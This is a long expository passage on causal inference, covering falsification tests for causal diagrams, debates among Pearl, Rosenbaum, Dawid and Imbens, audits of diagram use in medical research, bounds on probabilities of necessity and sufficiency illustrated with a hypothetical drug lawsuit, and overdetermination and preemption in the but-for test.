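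But perhaps the doctors did consider frailty, and 75 per cent of the treated severe patients were robust, compared with 50 per cent of the untreated. Suppose also that 60 per cent of robust severe patients and 20 per cent of frail ones recover, whether or not they receive the treatment. The recovery rate is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50 per cent with treatment and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 per cent without it, as in the hospital's records. Similar figures would account for the recovery rates of the mild patients. The treatment could therefore be useless, and we could not find this out by collecting more records of the same kind.

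In his comment on Pearl's paper, Robins called the assumption of no unmeasured confounding untestable in observational studies. If the hospital starts recording frailty, the investigator can test whether it is associated with treatment among patients with equally severe illness, but she still has to rule out anything else the doctors noticed and did not write down. Robins added that investigators often have only "shaky subject matter beliefs" to guide them when they leave out arrows.

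### Tests of whole diagrams

A diagram with a dozen variables may imply dozens of independencies, and some of these will fail in real data. It is hard to know how many failures are too many. No general-purpose test of conditional independence has a reliable false-alarm rate for every kind of data, and false alarms can become more common as the investigator holds more variables fixed.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compares a diagram with copies that keep the arrows in place but shuffle the names of the variables. Each copy predicts as many independencies as the original, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so false alarms should affect the copies and the original about equally. If fewer than 5 per cent of the copies have as few failed predictions as the original, the investigator concludes that her diagram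 is better than a random one.

She also has to check that the diagram makes distinctive predictions. The names in the chain exercise → mood → sleep can be arranged in six ways. Two of these put mood in the middle, and both imply that exercise and sleep are independent given mood. A third of the copies therefore fit any data exactly as well as the original, so the test is useless for a diagram this small.

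Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets for which researchers already had an accepted diagram:

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Predictions that failed | Shuffled copies that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling molecules in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | under 1% |
| Delays in a network of online services | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | under 1% |

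All three diagrams passed. The researchers then simulated experts with partial knowledge. On average, these experts' diagrams failed if they knew the links among 80 per cent of the variables or fewer, or if the number of arrows added, removed or reversed was at least half the number in the accepted diagram. On the cell data, two of three algorithms that infer diagrams from data produced diagrams not significantly better than random ones.

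Passing this test gives a diagram only modest support. The car diagram passed easily even though half of its predictions failed. Eulig and colleagues list unmeasured shared causes among the likely reasons for such failures, and these should most worry an investigator who wants to estimate an effect. They acknowledge that "better than random" may seem a low bar, and call a diagram that passes "corroborated (but not verified)". *Causal inference of post-transcriptional regulation timelines from long-read sequencing in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2025), which applied validation tests to diagrams of how plant cells process RNA, also warns that expert judgement remains essential because chains and forks fit the same data.

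Investigators may want to repair a diagram that fails. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* began with a diagram that had no arrows between outcomes such as whether a clinical trial had a control group and whether it was randomised. The researchers later judged this a mistake, because they had counted every trial without a control group as not randomised. They tested the independencies that a new diagram implied and added plausible arrows where the data contradicted those independencies. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but each new arrow can remove predictions. The revised diagram will also fit the data that guided the revision, so a real test of it would need new data.

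### The vitamin C studies

In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported on patients with advanced cancer whom they had treated with vitamin C. They had not randomised the treatment, but they believed the treated and untreated patients were close to random samples of the same population. They concluded that there was "strong evidence" that vitamin C prolongs survival. In 1985 Charles Moertel and colleagues repeated the comparison in a randomised trial and found no evidence that it does.

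In his comment on the 1995 paper, Rosenbaum gave both studies the same diagram, a single arrow from treatment to survival, and pointed out that only the randomised trial had reached the right answer. He argued that an assumption cannot support a conclusion unless the investigator has a warrant for it, meaning a good reason to believe it.

Pearl replied that the two studies have different diagrams. Without randomisation, something unmeasured, such as a patient's general health, may influence both treatment and survival. The diagram must then include this unmeasured common cause, and the effect is not identifiable. Randomisation removes the common cause's influence on treatment.

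Pearl's diagrams are the right ones, but Cameron and Pauling thought their groups were comparable and would presumably have drawn the diagram Rosenbaum attributed to them. That diagram implies no independence between variables that they could have tested, so their own data could not have shown them they were wrong. Drawing it would have made their assumption obvious, but Rosenbaum wanted to know why anyone should have believed that assumption.

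Randomisation was his first example of a warrant. A conclusion may also deserve belief because it would hold despite large errors in its assumptions, as he thought was true of the conclusion that heavy smoking causes lung cancer. In the earlier model where smoking was harmless, smokers had four times the cancer risk of non-smokers, and the gene responsible was four times as common among them. If heavy smokers have ten times the risk, a gene that explains the whole difference must be at least ten times as common among them, and it is hard to think of a plausible candidate. The hospital's result is much more fragile, because a hidden difference of 75 against 50 per cent was enough to explain it.

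Rosenbaum's remaining justification was the success of many different predictions. When asked how observational studies could get from association to causation, the statistician Ronald Fisher reportedly answered, "Make your theories elaborate." He meant that researchers should work out as many consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can and check each one. Rosenbaum considered this the opposite of looking for conditions that are barely sufficient to identify an effect.

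The front-door diagram illustrates his complaint. It yields a formula for the effect of smoking, but it implies no independence among smoking, tar and cancer, so data on those three variables cannot show that it is wrong. The oat farm diagram, by contrast, yields a testable prediction about the first eelworm count, and d-separation makes it easy to find such predictions in other diagrams. An investigator could therefore use Pearl's methods to follow Fisher's advice.

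### Assumptions from earlier studies

Freedman thought Pearl had stated the assumptions behind causal inference precisely, but wrote that "the next step must be validation". Dawid warned that because Pearl said so little about how to construct a diagram, readers might think this step unimportant, when it usually requires a major scientific effort. Imbens and Rubin feared that the methods would give researchers "a false sense of confidence", and said they would remain somewhat sceptical until they saw convincing applications.

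Pearl answered that science would make little progress if every study had to retest all its assumptions. Researchers should be able to use the conclusions of one study as assumptions in the next, and they need a language for writing those assumptions down. Later studies of vitamin C in cancer patients, for example, could include Moertel's result as a missing arrow. Pearl compared the warning about false confidence to keeping calculus from physics students in case they forget its assumptions, and he expected people to be careful with assumptions that everyone can see.

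Researchers must build on earlier results, but the vitamin C example also shows how an assumption can grow stronger from one study to the next. Moertel's trial tested high doses in patients with advanced cancer who had not had chemotherapy, and found no evidence of a benefit. In a diagram for the new study, a missing arrow from vitamin C to survival means that vitamin C has no direct effect on any patient. To omit the arrow, an investigator must assume that the trial would have detected any effect large enough to matter and that chemotherapy makes no difference. She could keep the arrow and note that the effect is probably small, but the do-calculus cannot use that information.

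### The dispute in economics

In his essay on why economists mostly use potential outcomes, Imbens grants that diagrams can be a powerful way to illustrate assumptions and that they make some causal questions easier to answer, especially in complex models with many variables. He then gives five features of potential outcomes that may explain their popularity. Pearl (2020) answers each of them in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*.

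Potential outcomes easily express assumptions such as monotonicity, for example that the offer of a drug never stops anyone from taking it. Pearl says his approach includes potential outcomes, so he can write down the same assumption. This is a fair answer for structural equations, but the arrows alone can't express monotonicity. Imbens also says potential outcomes handle effects that vary between people well, and Pearl replies that structural equations of unrestricted form have allowed for such effects from the start.

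Imbens also says that economists mostly use a few standard designs with few variables, for which they have settled the identification questions "once and for all". Pearl's reply is stronger here. Most instruments that economists use are valid only after adjustment for other variables, which are difficult to choose without a diagram. Suppose an economist estimates the effect of education on earnings, using distance to the nearest college as an instrument. If richer families live nearer to colleges, she should adjust for parents' income. If she also adjusts for the person's first job, she removes part of the effect of education.

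Imbens and Pearl also disagree about history. Imbens considers potential outcomes a natural fit for models of supply and demand, and thinks the emphasis on causes people can manipulate suits economists' interest in policy. Pearl replies that the founders of econometrics wrote equations between observable variables, and would have made damage a function of an earthquake's intensity without asking whether anyone could manipulate earthquakes.

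Finally, Imbens argues that work on potential outcomes has always been closely connected with study design and estimation. He complains that Pearl's books contain little about where a diagram comes from or how to estimate an effect from a limited sample. Economists have put much effort into such problems, including how to handle an instrument that only weakly influences the treatment. Pearl responds mainly by criticising researchers who think that propensity scores reduce confounding, which may be deserved but does not answer Imbens's complaint.

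Imbens also argues that economists adopt methods when they see them work. He cites the regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the pass mark for a scholarship. Psychologists developed it in the early 1960s, but economists ignored it until several applications caught their attention around 2000. He says the literature on diagrams offered only "toy" models, and suggests that Pearl and Mackenzie should have worked through real examples with subject experts.

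Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in this, but blames economists for discouraging one another from using diagrams. In epidemiology, he says, diagrams have become "a second language". He adds that nobody can objectively verify the results of the economists' own celebrated studies. If so, the same is true of most studies that use diagrams. The popularity of diagrams in epidemiology is evidence that researchers find them useful, but not that the results are more accurate.

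### Diagrams in published health research

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal diagrams. Only 144 (62 per cent) made a diagram available to readers. In 115 (49 per cent), the researchers stated which variables the diagram required them to adjust for, and in 95 (41 per cent) they used exactly that adjustment for their main results. None reported testing a diagram against the data.

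The typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so a researcher who draws such a diagram assumes there is no direct effect within 37 of those pairs. Only eight of the 144 studies cited evidence for any of their arrows. Tennant and colleagues consider this lack of evidence less serious than it sounds, because leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one. They recommend drawing an arrow between any two variables unless there is a good reason not to. This guards against overlooking a confounder, but a diagram with every possible arrow makes no testable predictions, so the advice conflicts with Fisher's.

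The most prominent medical journals have similar problems. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 diagrams from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*:

| | Number of diagrams |
|---|---|
| Researchers said they drew the diagram at the design stage | 26 of 72 |
| Researchers cited published evidence for arrows | 11 of 72 |
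| Adjustment differed from what the diagram indicated | 39 of 72 |
| Adjustment left out some of the diagram's confounders | 19 of 67 |
| Adjustment included variables the diagram did not call for | 23 of 72 |

Researchers left out confounders in 19 cases, 15 of them because of missing data. The extra variables are harder to excuse, since some of them were not in the diagram at all. Deng and Du did not examine whether the discrepancies changed any results, and some would have done no harm, such as adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome. But they excluded studies whose diagrams were unavailable, so their figures probably overstate how open practice is.

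Many researchers who ask causal questions do not present a diagram. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* reviewed 130 observational studies that asked such questions, almost two thirds of them from two leading epidemiology journals. In 82 per cent, the researchers identified a set of variables to control for confounding, but only 31 per cent presented a diagram. Researchers have also had limited help with learning to draw diagrams. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of guidance on the subject, included just eleven papers and other resources.

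Some researchers now ask language models to propose the arrows. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) measured one model's accuracy on standard diagrams with known arrows. The model was right 93.3 per cent of the time about which way an arrow points, but only 66.4 per cent of the time about whether there is an arrow. On one diagram, its accuracy about whether there is an arrow was 43.9 per cent, worse than random guessing. Some of its mistakes were reasonable. For instance, in a diagram for monitoring hospital patients, a kinked breathing tube has no effect on blood bypassing the lungs, although one might expect it to.

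*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) found a similar weakness. Diagrams from language models contained more of the true relationships than diagrams that algorithms inferred from data alone, but also more spurious ones. According to *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), researchers have shown that a single prompt gives accurate results only for diagrams of up to five variables in well-understood settings. The typical diagram in Tennant's review has more than twice as many variables.

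### Comparisons with randomised trials

Tennant and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether diagrams make estimates more accurate. A randomised trial of the same question can help check this, but it tests the whole observational analysis, not just the diagram.

Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, made such a check for a heart attack treatment in which doctors suck the clot out of the blocked artery. A Scandinavian trial had found that the treatment made no difference to the risk of death or another heart attack within a year. Matthews and colleagues used Swedish patient records to imitate a similar trial. They estimated that the treatment changed the one-year risk by 0.7 percentage points for death (95 per cent confidence interval −0.7 to 2.0) and by −0.2 points for a heart attack (−1.3 to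 1.0).

Because these results agreed with the trial, the researchers then estimated effects over three years and for types of patients who were too rare in the trial. The agreement gives them the kind of justification Rosenbaum wanted. It makes strong confounding in the first year unlikely, unless several biases happened to cancel out. It is weaker evidence against confounding by a hidden illness that influences the choice of treatment but takes two or three years to kill.

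Investigators can also test an analysis on a question with a known answer. In the clofibrate trial, patients who took their placebo pills reliably were much less likely to die than those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so a good adjustment should remove most of that gap. Some researchers had cited the gap as evidence that adjusting for how reliably patients take their pills does not generally work. Murray and Hernán (2018) dispute this in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. They report that a simple analysis had already shown that valid adjustment was possible in this trial. They also reanalysed the data with newer methods that weight patients by the inverse of a probability, much as in the hospital calculation.

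This is encouraging, but the placebo group is an unusually favourable case. An analyst who still found a large effect after adjustment would know that she had left something out. With a real drug, she does not know the right answer, so a large effect could mean either that the drug works or that she has missed a common cause.

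## Necessity and sufficiency of a cause

A randomised trial can establish that a drug raises the death rate. But if a patient takes the drug and dies, his family will want to know whether he would have lived without it. A court hearing the family's claim has to answer that question, which is different in kind from a question about a causal effect.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. In the hospital example they look like this:

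| Level | Question | What an answer generally requires |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many treated patients recover? | The distribution of the measured variables |
| Intervention | How many patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone? | A trial, or that distribution and a causal diagram |
| Counterfactual | Would this treated patient, who recovered, have recovered without treatment? | The structural equations and the distribution of the disturbances |

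Complete knowledge at one level can leave questions at the next level unanswered. Survey answers could not show whether exercise, mood and sleep formed a chain or a fork, and even a perfect trial could not show which of the hospital's two recovery equations was correct.

### Computing a counterfactual

Anyone who has the structural equations can work out a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the disturbances from what actually happened.
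2. Replace the equation for the cause with the supposed value.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the inferred disturbances.

Suppose a plot's oat yield in tonnes is Y = 0.5X + ε_Y, where X is 1 if the farmer fumigated and 0 otherwise. If a fumigated plot yielded 3 tonnes, its disturbance ε_Y was 2.5. Without the fumigant, X would have been 0 and the disturbance would have been the same, so the plot would have yielded 2.5 tonnes.

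Usually the evidence only narrows down the values of the disturbances. In the first version of the hospital's recovery equation, ε_Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a severe patient recovers with treatment if it is below 0.5 and without treatment if it is below 0.4. If a treated severe patient recovered, his ε_Y must have been below 0.5. He would not have recovered without treatment if it was between 0.4 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. In the other version, separate and independent disturbances determine recovery with and without treatment. His recovery is therefore no evidence of how he would have fared without treatment, and the probability that he would not have recovered is 60 per cent.

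The second step is an intervention, as Tian and Pearl (2000) point out in *Probabilities of causation*, so it does not change how ill the patient was. Supposing that he had gone untreated gives no reason to think he was only mildly ill, although most of the hospital's untreated patients are.

### Three probabilities of causation

Let X and Y be 1 when the cause and the outcome are present and 0 when they are absent, so that Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without the cause. Tian and Pearl define a probability of necessity (PN), one of sufficiency (PS) and one of both together (PNS):

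PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

Mueller (2021), in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, illustrates PN and PS with a trip to the beach during the Covid-19 pandemic. If you went and caught the disease, PN is the probability that you would have avoided it by staying at home. If you stayed at home and remained well, PS is the probability that you would have caught it by going. PNS is the proportion of the whole population who would catch it if they went but not if they stayed at home.

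Anyone for whom the cause makes this difference has either both the cause and the outcome or neither, so

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

A cause can be necessary for an effect but rarely sufficient to produce it. Tian and Pearl consider a fire that started when someone struck a match. The fire would not have happened if either the match or the oxygen had been missing, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 for both. Striking a match is likely to start a fire because there is nearly always oxygen in a room, whereas supplying oxygen rarely starts one because there is rarely a burning match. The match therefore has a much higher probability of sufficiency (PS), which may be why people name it as the cause.

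Courts care more about PN than PS. A shot fired from 1,000 metres is unlikely to hit anyone, so its PS is low, but if it kills someone, the shooter is clearly responsible. PN is harder to use for judging responsibility when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome (see "When another cause would have produced the same outcome").

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose that in an enormous trial, with no dropouts, half of each arm has the outcome. At least two populations would produce this result:

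| How people respond | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with or without treatment | 50% | 0% |
| Outcome only with treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Outcome only without treatment | 0% | 50% |
| No outcome either way | 50% | 0% |

In population A the treatment affects nobody, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0. In population B it causes the outcome in half of people and prevents it in the other half. Every treated person with the outcome belongs to the half in whom the treatment causes it, so PN is 1. A larger trial would not distinguish the populations, because the outcome rate would be one half in both arms of either population.

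Mueller describes a similar trial in which 40 per cent of patients in each arm recover. A regulator would call the treatment ineffective. It may do nothing, or it may cure 40 per cent of patients and stop another 40 per cent from recovering.

### Bounds and monotonicity

The data often do limit PN. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 workers exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 unexposed workers, and that there is no confounding. Without the chemical, about 100 of the exposed workers would have become ill. Even if all 100 are among the 300 who became ill, the other 200 became ill because of the chemical, so PN is at least 200/300, or about 0.67.

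It could be higher, because the chemical might protect some workers. If it protected all 100 of those who would otherwise have become ill, then it caused all 300 cases and PN is 1. Monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome in any individual, rules this out and makes PN exactly 0.67. With no confounding and monotonicity, the general formula is

PN = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 1 | X = 1).

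This equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, here 0.3/0.1 = 3. Under the same assumptions, PNS is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and PS is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Epidemiologists often call the formula for PN the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the formula only compares two observed rates, and it doesn't measure attribution unless both assumptions hold.

If there is confounding, an investigator can combine observational data with the causal effect from a trial. Tian and Pearl searched all the mixtures of response types that fit both sources for the smallest and largest possible PN. The result is

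max{0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)} ≤ PN

PN ≤ min{1, [P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)}.

The reasoning is the same as for the workers. If nobody were exposed, the people with the outcome would be the unexposed people who already have it and the exposed people who would have it without exposure. Subtracting the unexposed cases gives the size of the second group. The lower bound on PN comes from placing as many of that group as possible among the exposed people who have the outcome, and the upper bound comes from placing as many as possible among those the cause protected. Some population fits the data at each bound, so narrowing the range requires more data or more assumptions. Under monotonicity the cause protects nobody, so PN equals the lower bound.

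In the hospital, 65 per cent of patients recover, 60 per cent would recover if nobody were treated, and 29 per cent are treated and recover. PN is therefore between 0.05/0.29 = 0.17 and 0.26/0.29 = 0.90. The first recovery equation implies 0.17 and the second implies 0.48.

Data from both sources can also refute monotonicity, which implies

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

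The hospital's figures are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, so they pass this test. But the recovery equation in which treatment harms 14 per cent of patients would give the same figures, so passing is weak evidence for monotonicity.

### More likely than not

According to Tian and Pearl, the common legal standard requires a plaintiff to show it is "more probable than not" that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. This means showing that PN is above 0.5. Courts have often asked instead whether the risk ratio is above 2. Without confounding, a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5, so the exposed workers, with a ratio of 3, would meet the standard.

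A risk ratio below 2 does not guarantee that PN is below 0.5. If the risks were 0.15 and 0.10, PN would be at least 0.33 but could be as high as 1. A court that rejects every claim with a ratio below 2 is in effect assuming monotonicity, which here means that the chemical never protects anyone. This assumption always favours the defendant because it gives the lowest PN that the data allow. If the chemical did protect some workers, it would have to make additional workers ill to produce the same risks.

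Freedman and another statistician, Philip Stark, doubted that such evidence could settle an individual claim, because it cannot account for everything specific to the plaintiff. They were writing about people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court insisted on every relevant detail, PN would always be 0 or 1 and nobody could work out which. They think lawmakers meant courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist.

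This reading of the standard is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on what researchers happened to measure. Suppose that half the workers carry a gene that makes them sensitive to the chemical. Their risk is 0.5 with exposure and 0.1 without, while everyone else's risk is 0.1 either way. The overall risks are still 0.3 and 0.1. Under monotonicity, PN is 0.8 for a sick worker with the gene and 0 for one without it. If nobody has discovered the gene, 0.67 is the right probability for a sick worker chosen at random, and a court would compensate both kinds of worker.

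### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit to demonstrate what trial and observational data can establish together. Mr A chose to take a drug to relieve a symptom, and died. The court has these death rates:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 per 1,000 | 14 per 1,000 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 per 1,000 | 28 per 1,000 |

The manufacturer argues that the trial found only a small increase in deaths. If we applied the attributable fraction to the trial, PN would be 2/16, or 0.125. The observational data seem even better for the manufacturer, because patients who chose the drug were much less likely to die than those who did not.

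Yet the two sources together imply that the drug killed Mr A. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, half of whom chose the drug, the trial's death rate of 14 per 1,000 without the drug implies 28 deaths if nobody had taken it. The 28 patients who avoided the drug and died account for all of these deaths. None of the patients who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, so it caused both deaths among them. In the formula, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. The drug looked safe because terminally ill patients avoided it.

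The paper's arithmetic is correct, including its bounds of 0.002 to 0.016 for PNS and 0.002 to 0.031 for PS, but its conclusion is very fragile. If 15 per 1,000 had died in the trial's control arm instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would have been 0. In a trial with 1,000 patients per arm, chance alone could easily change the number of deaths by three or four. Tian and Pearl give their counts in thousands, so each group would have a million people, but even then the lower bound would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3. The argument also requires the trial's volunteers to be representative of the patients who chose for themselves. If the volunteers were slightly healthier, the court could reach the wrong verdict.

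Mueller applies the same bounds to a hypothetical vaccine shortage. In a trial, vaccination raises survival from 37 to 57 per cent among older people and from 45 to 55 per cent among younger people. From the trial alone, PNS is between 20 and 57 per cent for the older group and between 10 and 55 per cent for the younger. Mueller argues that realistic observational data could narrow these ranges to 20–40 and 40–55 per cent, which would give younger people priority instead of older people.

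If the health authority vaccinates whole age groups, it would save 20 lives per 100 older people but only 10 per 100 younger people, so the younger group's high PNS is not a reason to favour it. If at least 40 per cent of younger people survive only with the vaccine, at least 30 per cent must survive only without it, because the trial found a net benefit of 10 percentage points. The high PNS would be a reason to favour the younger group if someone could tell in advance who would benefit.

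The observational data would also have to be unusual. A lower bound of 40 per cent requires that either 85 per cent or only 15 per cent of younger people survive when they choose for themselves whether to be vaccinated. They would have to be remarkably good or bad at guessing how the vaccine would affect them.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

In his comment on Pearl's 1995 paper, Dawid distinguished questions about the "effects of causes" from those about the "causes of effects". A doctor who asks what a treatment would do is asking the first kind of question. Dawid's example of a question about the causes of effects was a lawsuit over whether a father's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia.

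Dawid accepted that the lawsuit requires a counterfactual, but doubted that anyone could study one empirically. Data can bound counterfactual probabilities, but he expected these bounds to be useful only when they practically determine the functions in the structural equations. To learn those functions, researchers would have to observe the disturbances and break the whole process into deterministic steps, which he thought "quite unattainable" in most branches of science. (Neural networks are an exception, since a researcher can rerun one on the same input with a single component changed; see "What component tests can establish".) He warned that conclusions about the causes of effects would be very sensitive to how the investigator specified the model.

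Pearl replied that he and Alexander Balke had found informative bounds without knowing either the functions or the disturbances. He added that an investigator who knows the form of the equations, for example that they are linear, need only estimate their coefficients by standard methods. For the oat plot, the answer of 2.5 tonnes was exact because the equation gave every plot the same benefit from fumigation, which is a stronger assumption than monotonicity. A trial might refute that assumption but could not confirm it.

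Dawid seems to have been too pessimistic about bounds. A well-conducted study with a risk ratio of 3 shows that PN is above 0.5, even though it reveals little about the functions. But he was right that PN is sensitive to the model. The hospital's range of 0.17 to 0.90 would not settle a lawsuit, and an investigator who reported a single figure would be relying on her choice of recovery equation.

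In later work Dawid also objected to assigning a joint probability to Y(1) and Y(0), which nobody can observe together. Tian and Pearl answer that both are functions of the same disturbances, so a distribution over the disturbances gives them a joint distribution. This makes PN meaningful within a model, but it does not help anyone choose between models that fit the same data, which was Dawid's original complaint.

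Dawid has since worked on the bounds himself. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* that he and his colleagues defined the probability of causation in 2014 as P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1). This definition conditions on how a person would respond to the exposure but not on whether the person was exposed, which matters when people choose their own exposure. In the drug lawsuit, Dawid's quantity is between 0.125 and 1, and exactly 0.125 under monotonicity, whereas PN is 1. PN seems the better measure for Mr A, because his choosing the drug is evidence that he was not terminally ill.

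### How tight the bounds get

Zhang and colleagues calculated PN for a job-training programme by combining a trial of 445 people with observational records. PN here is the probability that a trained person who earned more than $2,650 would have earned less without the training. They found it was between 0.17 and 0.88, or exactly 0.17 under monotonicity, the assumption that training never lowers anyone's income category. Nearly all of the precision therefore comes from this assumption, which could be false if, say, someone missed a good job while attending the course.

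Monotonicity narrows the bounds less when the outcome has more than two values. Even under monotonicity, the probability that people who ended up with a medium income, up to $2,650, would have had no income without training is only known to be between 0.31 and 0.89. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies outcomes such as blood pressure and narrows the bounds by assuming, for example, that people who would have high values with the treatment also tend to have high values without it. This assumption is often more plausible than monotonicity, but experts have to judge how strong the tendency is, because nobody can observe both values in one person.

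Dividing people into groups by characteristics that the treatment does not affect can also narrow the bounds. Suppose that half the participants were men in the trial in which half of each arm had the outcome. If the outcome occurred in 80 per cent of men with treatment and 20 per cent without, and the reverse was true of women, then PN is at least 0.75 among men. Men make up 80 per cent of the treated people with the outcome, so the overall PN is at least 0.6.

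Suppose instead that sex made no difference, and that both arms had equal numbers of older and younger people, with the outcome occurring in 90 per cent of the older and 10 per cent of the younger. Of every 100 treated older people, 90 had the outcome. Only about 10 of the 100 would have avoided it without treatment, so the treatment caused at most about 10 of those 90 cases. Among 100 treated younger people there were 10 cases, and the treatment could have caused all of them. The treatment therefore caused at most 20 of the 100 cases in the two groups, and PN is at most 0.2.

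Grouping does not always raise the lower bound. For example, learning about the gene for sensitivity to the chemical would leave the bound for workers as a whole at 0.67. Dawid and Monica Musio showed that grouping raises the bound only if the cause increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others, as Deja (2026) explains in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*.

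Deja simulated populations in which three hidden types of people responded differently to a treatment. In one setting, using all the measured characteristics reduced the width of the bounds on PN from 0.347 to 0.171. This calculation had no sampling error. A real study would have very few people with each combination of characteristics, so Deja developed a method that sorts people into a few groups by their predicted choices and outcomes. With 1,500 people, using these groups reduced the average width of the 95 per cent interval for PNS from 0.335 to 0.265. With 300 people, it made the interval wider, and Deja recommends not using groups when each arm has fewer than a few hundred people.

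Knowing part of the causal diagram can also help. For example, a treatment that acts only through one mediator cannot make a difference to anyone whose mediator it leaves unchanged. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) turn such knowledge into constraints and search by computer for the lowest and highest PNS consistent with them. Their method can combine characteristics recorded in separate datasets.

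| What the investigator uses | Average width of the PNS bounds without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Six characteristics, each with separate data | 0.397 | 0.317 |
| One confounder and one mediator | 0.283 | 0.231 |

These are averages over 1,000 simulated populations for each diagram. The gains over simpler methods were small. The best single characteristic would have reduced the width to 0.325 instead of 0.317, and the confounder alone would have reduced it to 0.242 instead of 0.231. Using a mediator also makes the search harder, and if the search stops before it finds the true extremes, the reported bounds will be too narrow.

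All these bounds depend on estimated probabilities. In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculated that a trial and an observational study with 1,921 people each are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05, even in the worst case. An earlier rule required 6,147 people in the trial. In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people in each study.

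They did not calculate the corresponding number for PN, which could be much larger because the formula divides by the proportion of people who have both the cause and the outcome. If that proportion is one in ten, an error of 0.05 in the numerator changes the bound by 0.5. For an injury as rare as Mr A's, the same error would make the bound useless.

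## When another cause would have produced the same outcome

Mr A's family had to show that he would have lived if he had not taken the drug. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have occurred but for X. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a case passes this test. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome, a defect that Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, traces back to at least 1925.

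### Two fires and two stones

Suppose two arsonists start fires that reach a house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Let F₁ and F₂ be 1 if the first and second fires occur, and H be 1 if the house burns:

F₁ = 1

F₂ = 1

H = max(F₁, F₂)

If we set either F₁ or F₂ to 0, H is still 1 because the other fire is enough to burn the house. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the house to burn, so each arsonist could use the other's crime as a defence.

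In preemption, one cause gets there first. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives slightly earlier and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use separate variables for the throws (S and B) and the hits:

S = 1

B = 1

S_hit = S

B_hit = 1 if B = 1 and S_hit = 0, and otherwise 0

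Shatter = max(S_hit, B_hit)

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have hit the bottle and shattered it. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test. Billy's fails it too, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two throws, although hardly anyone would say that Billy broke the bottle.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause need only be connected to its effect by a chain of events, each of which passes the but-for test for the next. This works when Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't. By the time her stone is in the air, Billy has decided not to throw, so the shattering depends on the stone's flight and the flight depends on her throw. But if both throw, the last link fails the test, because Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle even if Suzy's had vanished in mid-air.

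Lewis's proposal also counts too many things as causes. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a stone at a window and Billy blocks the stone. Her throw causes the block, and the block keeps the window intact, but most people would deny that her throw keeps the window intact.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

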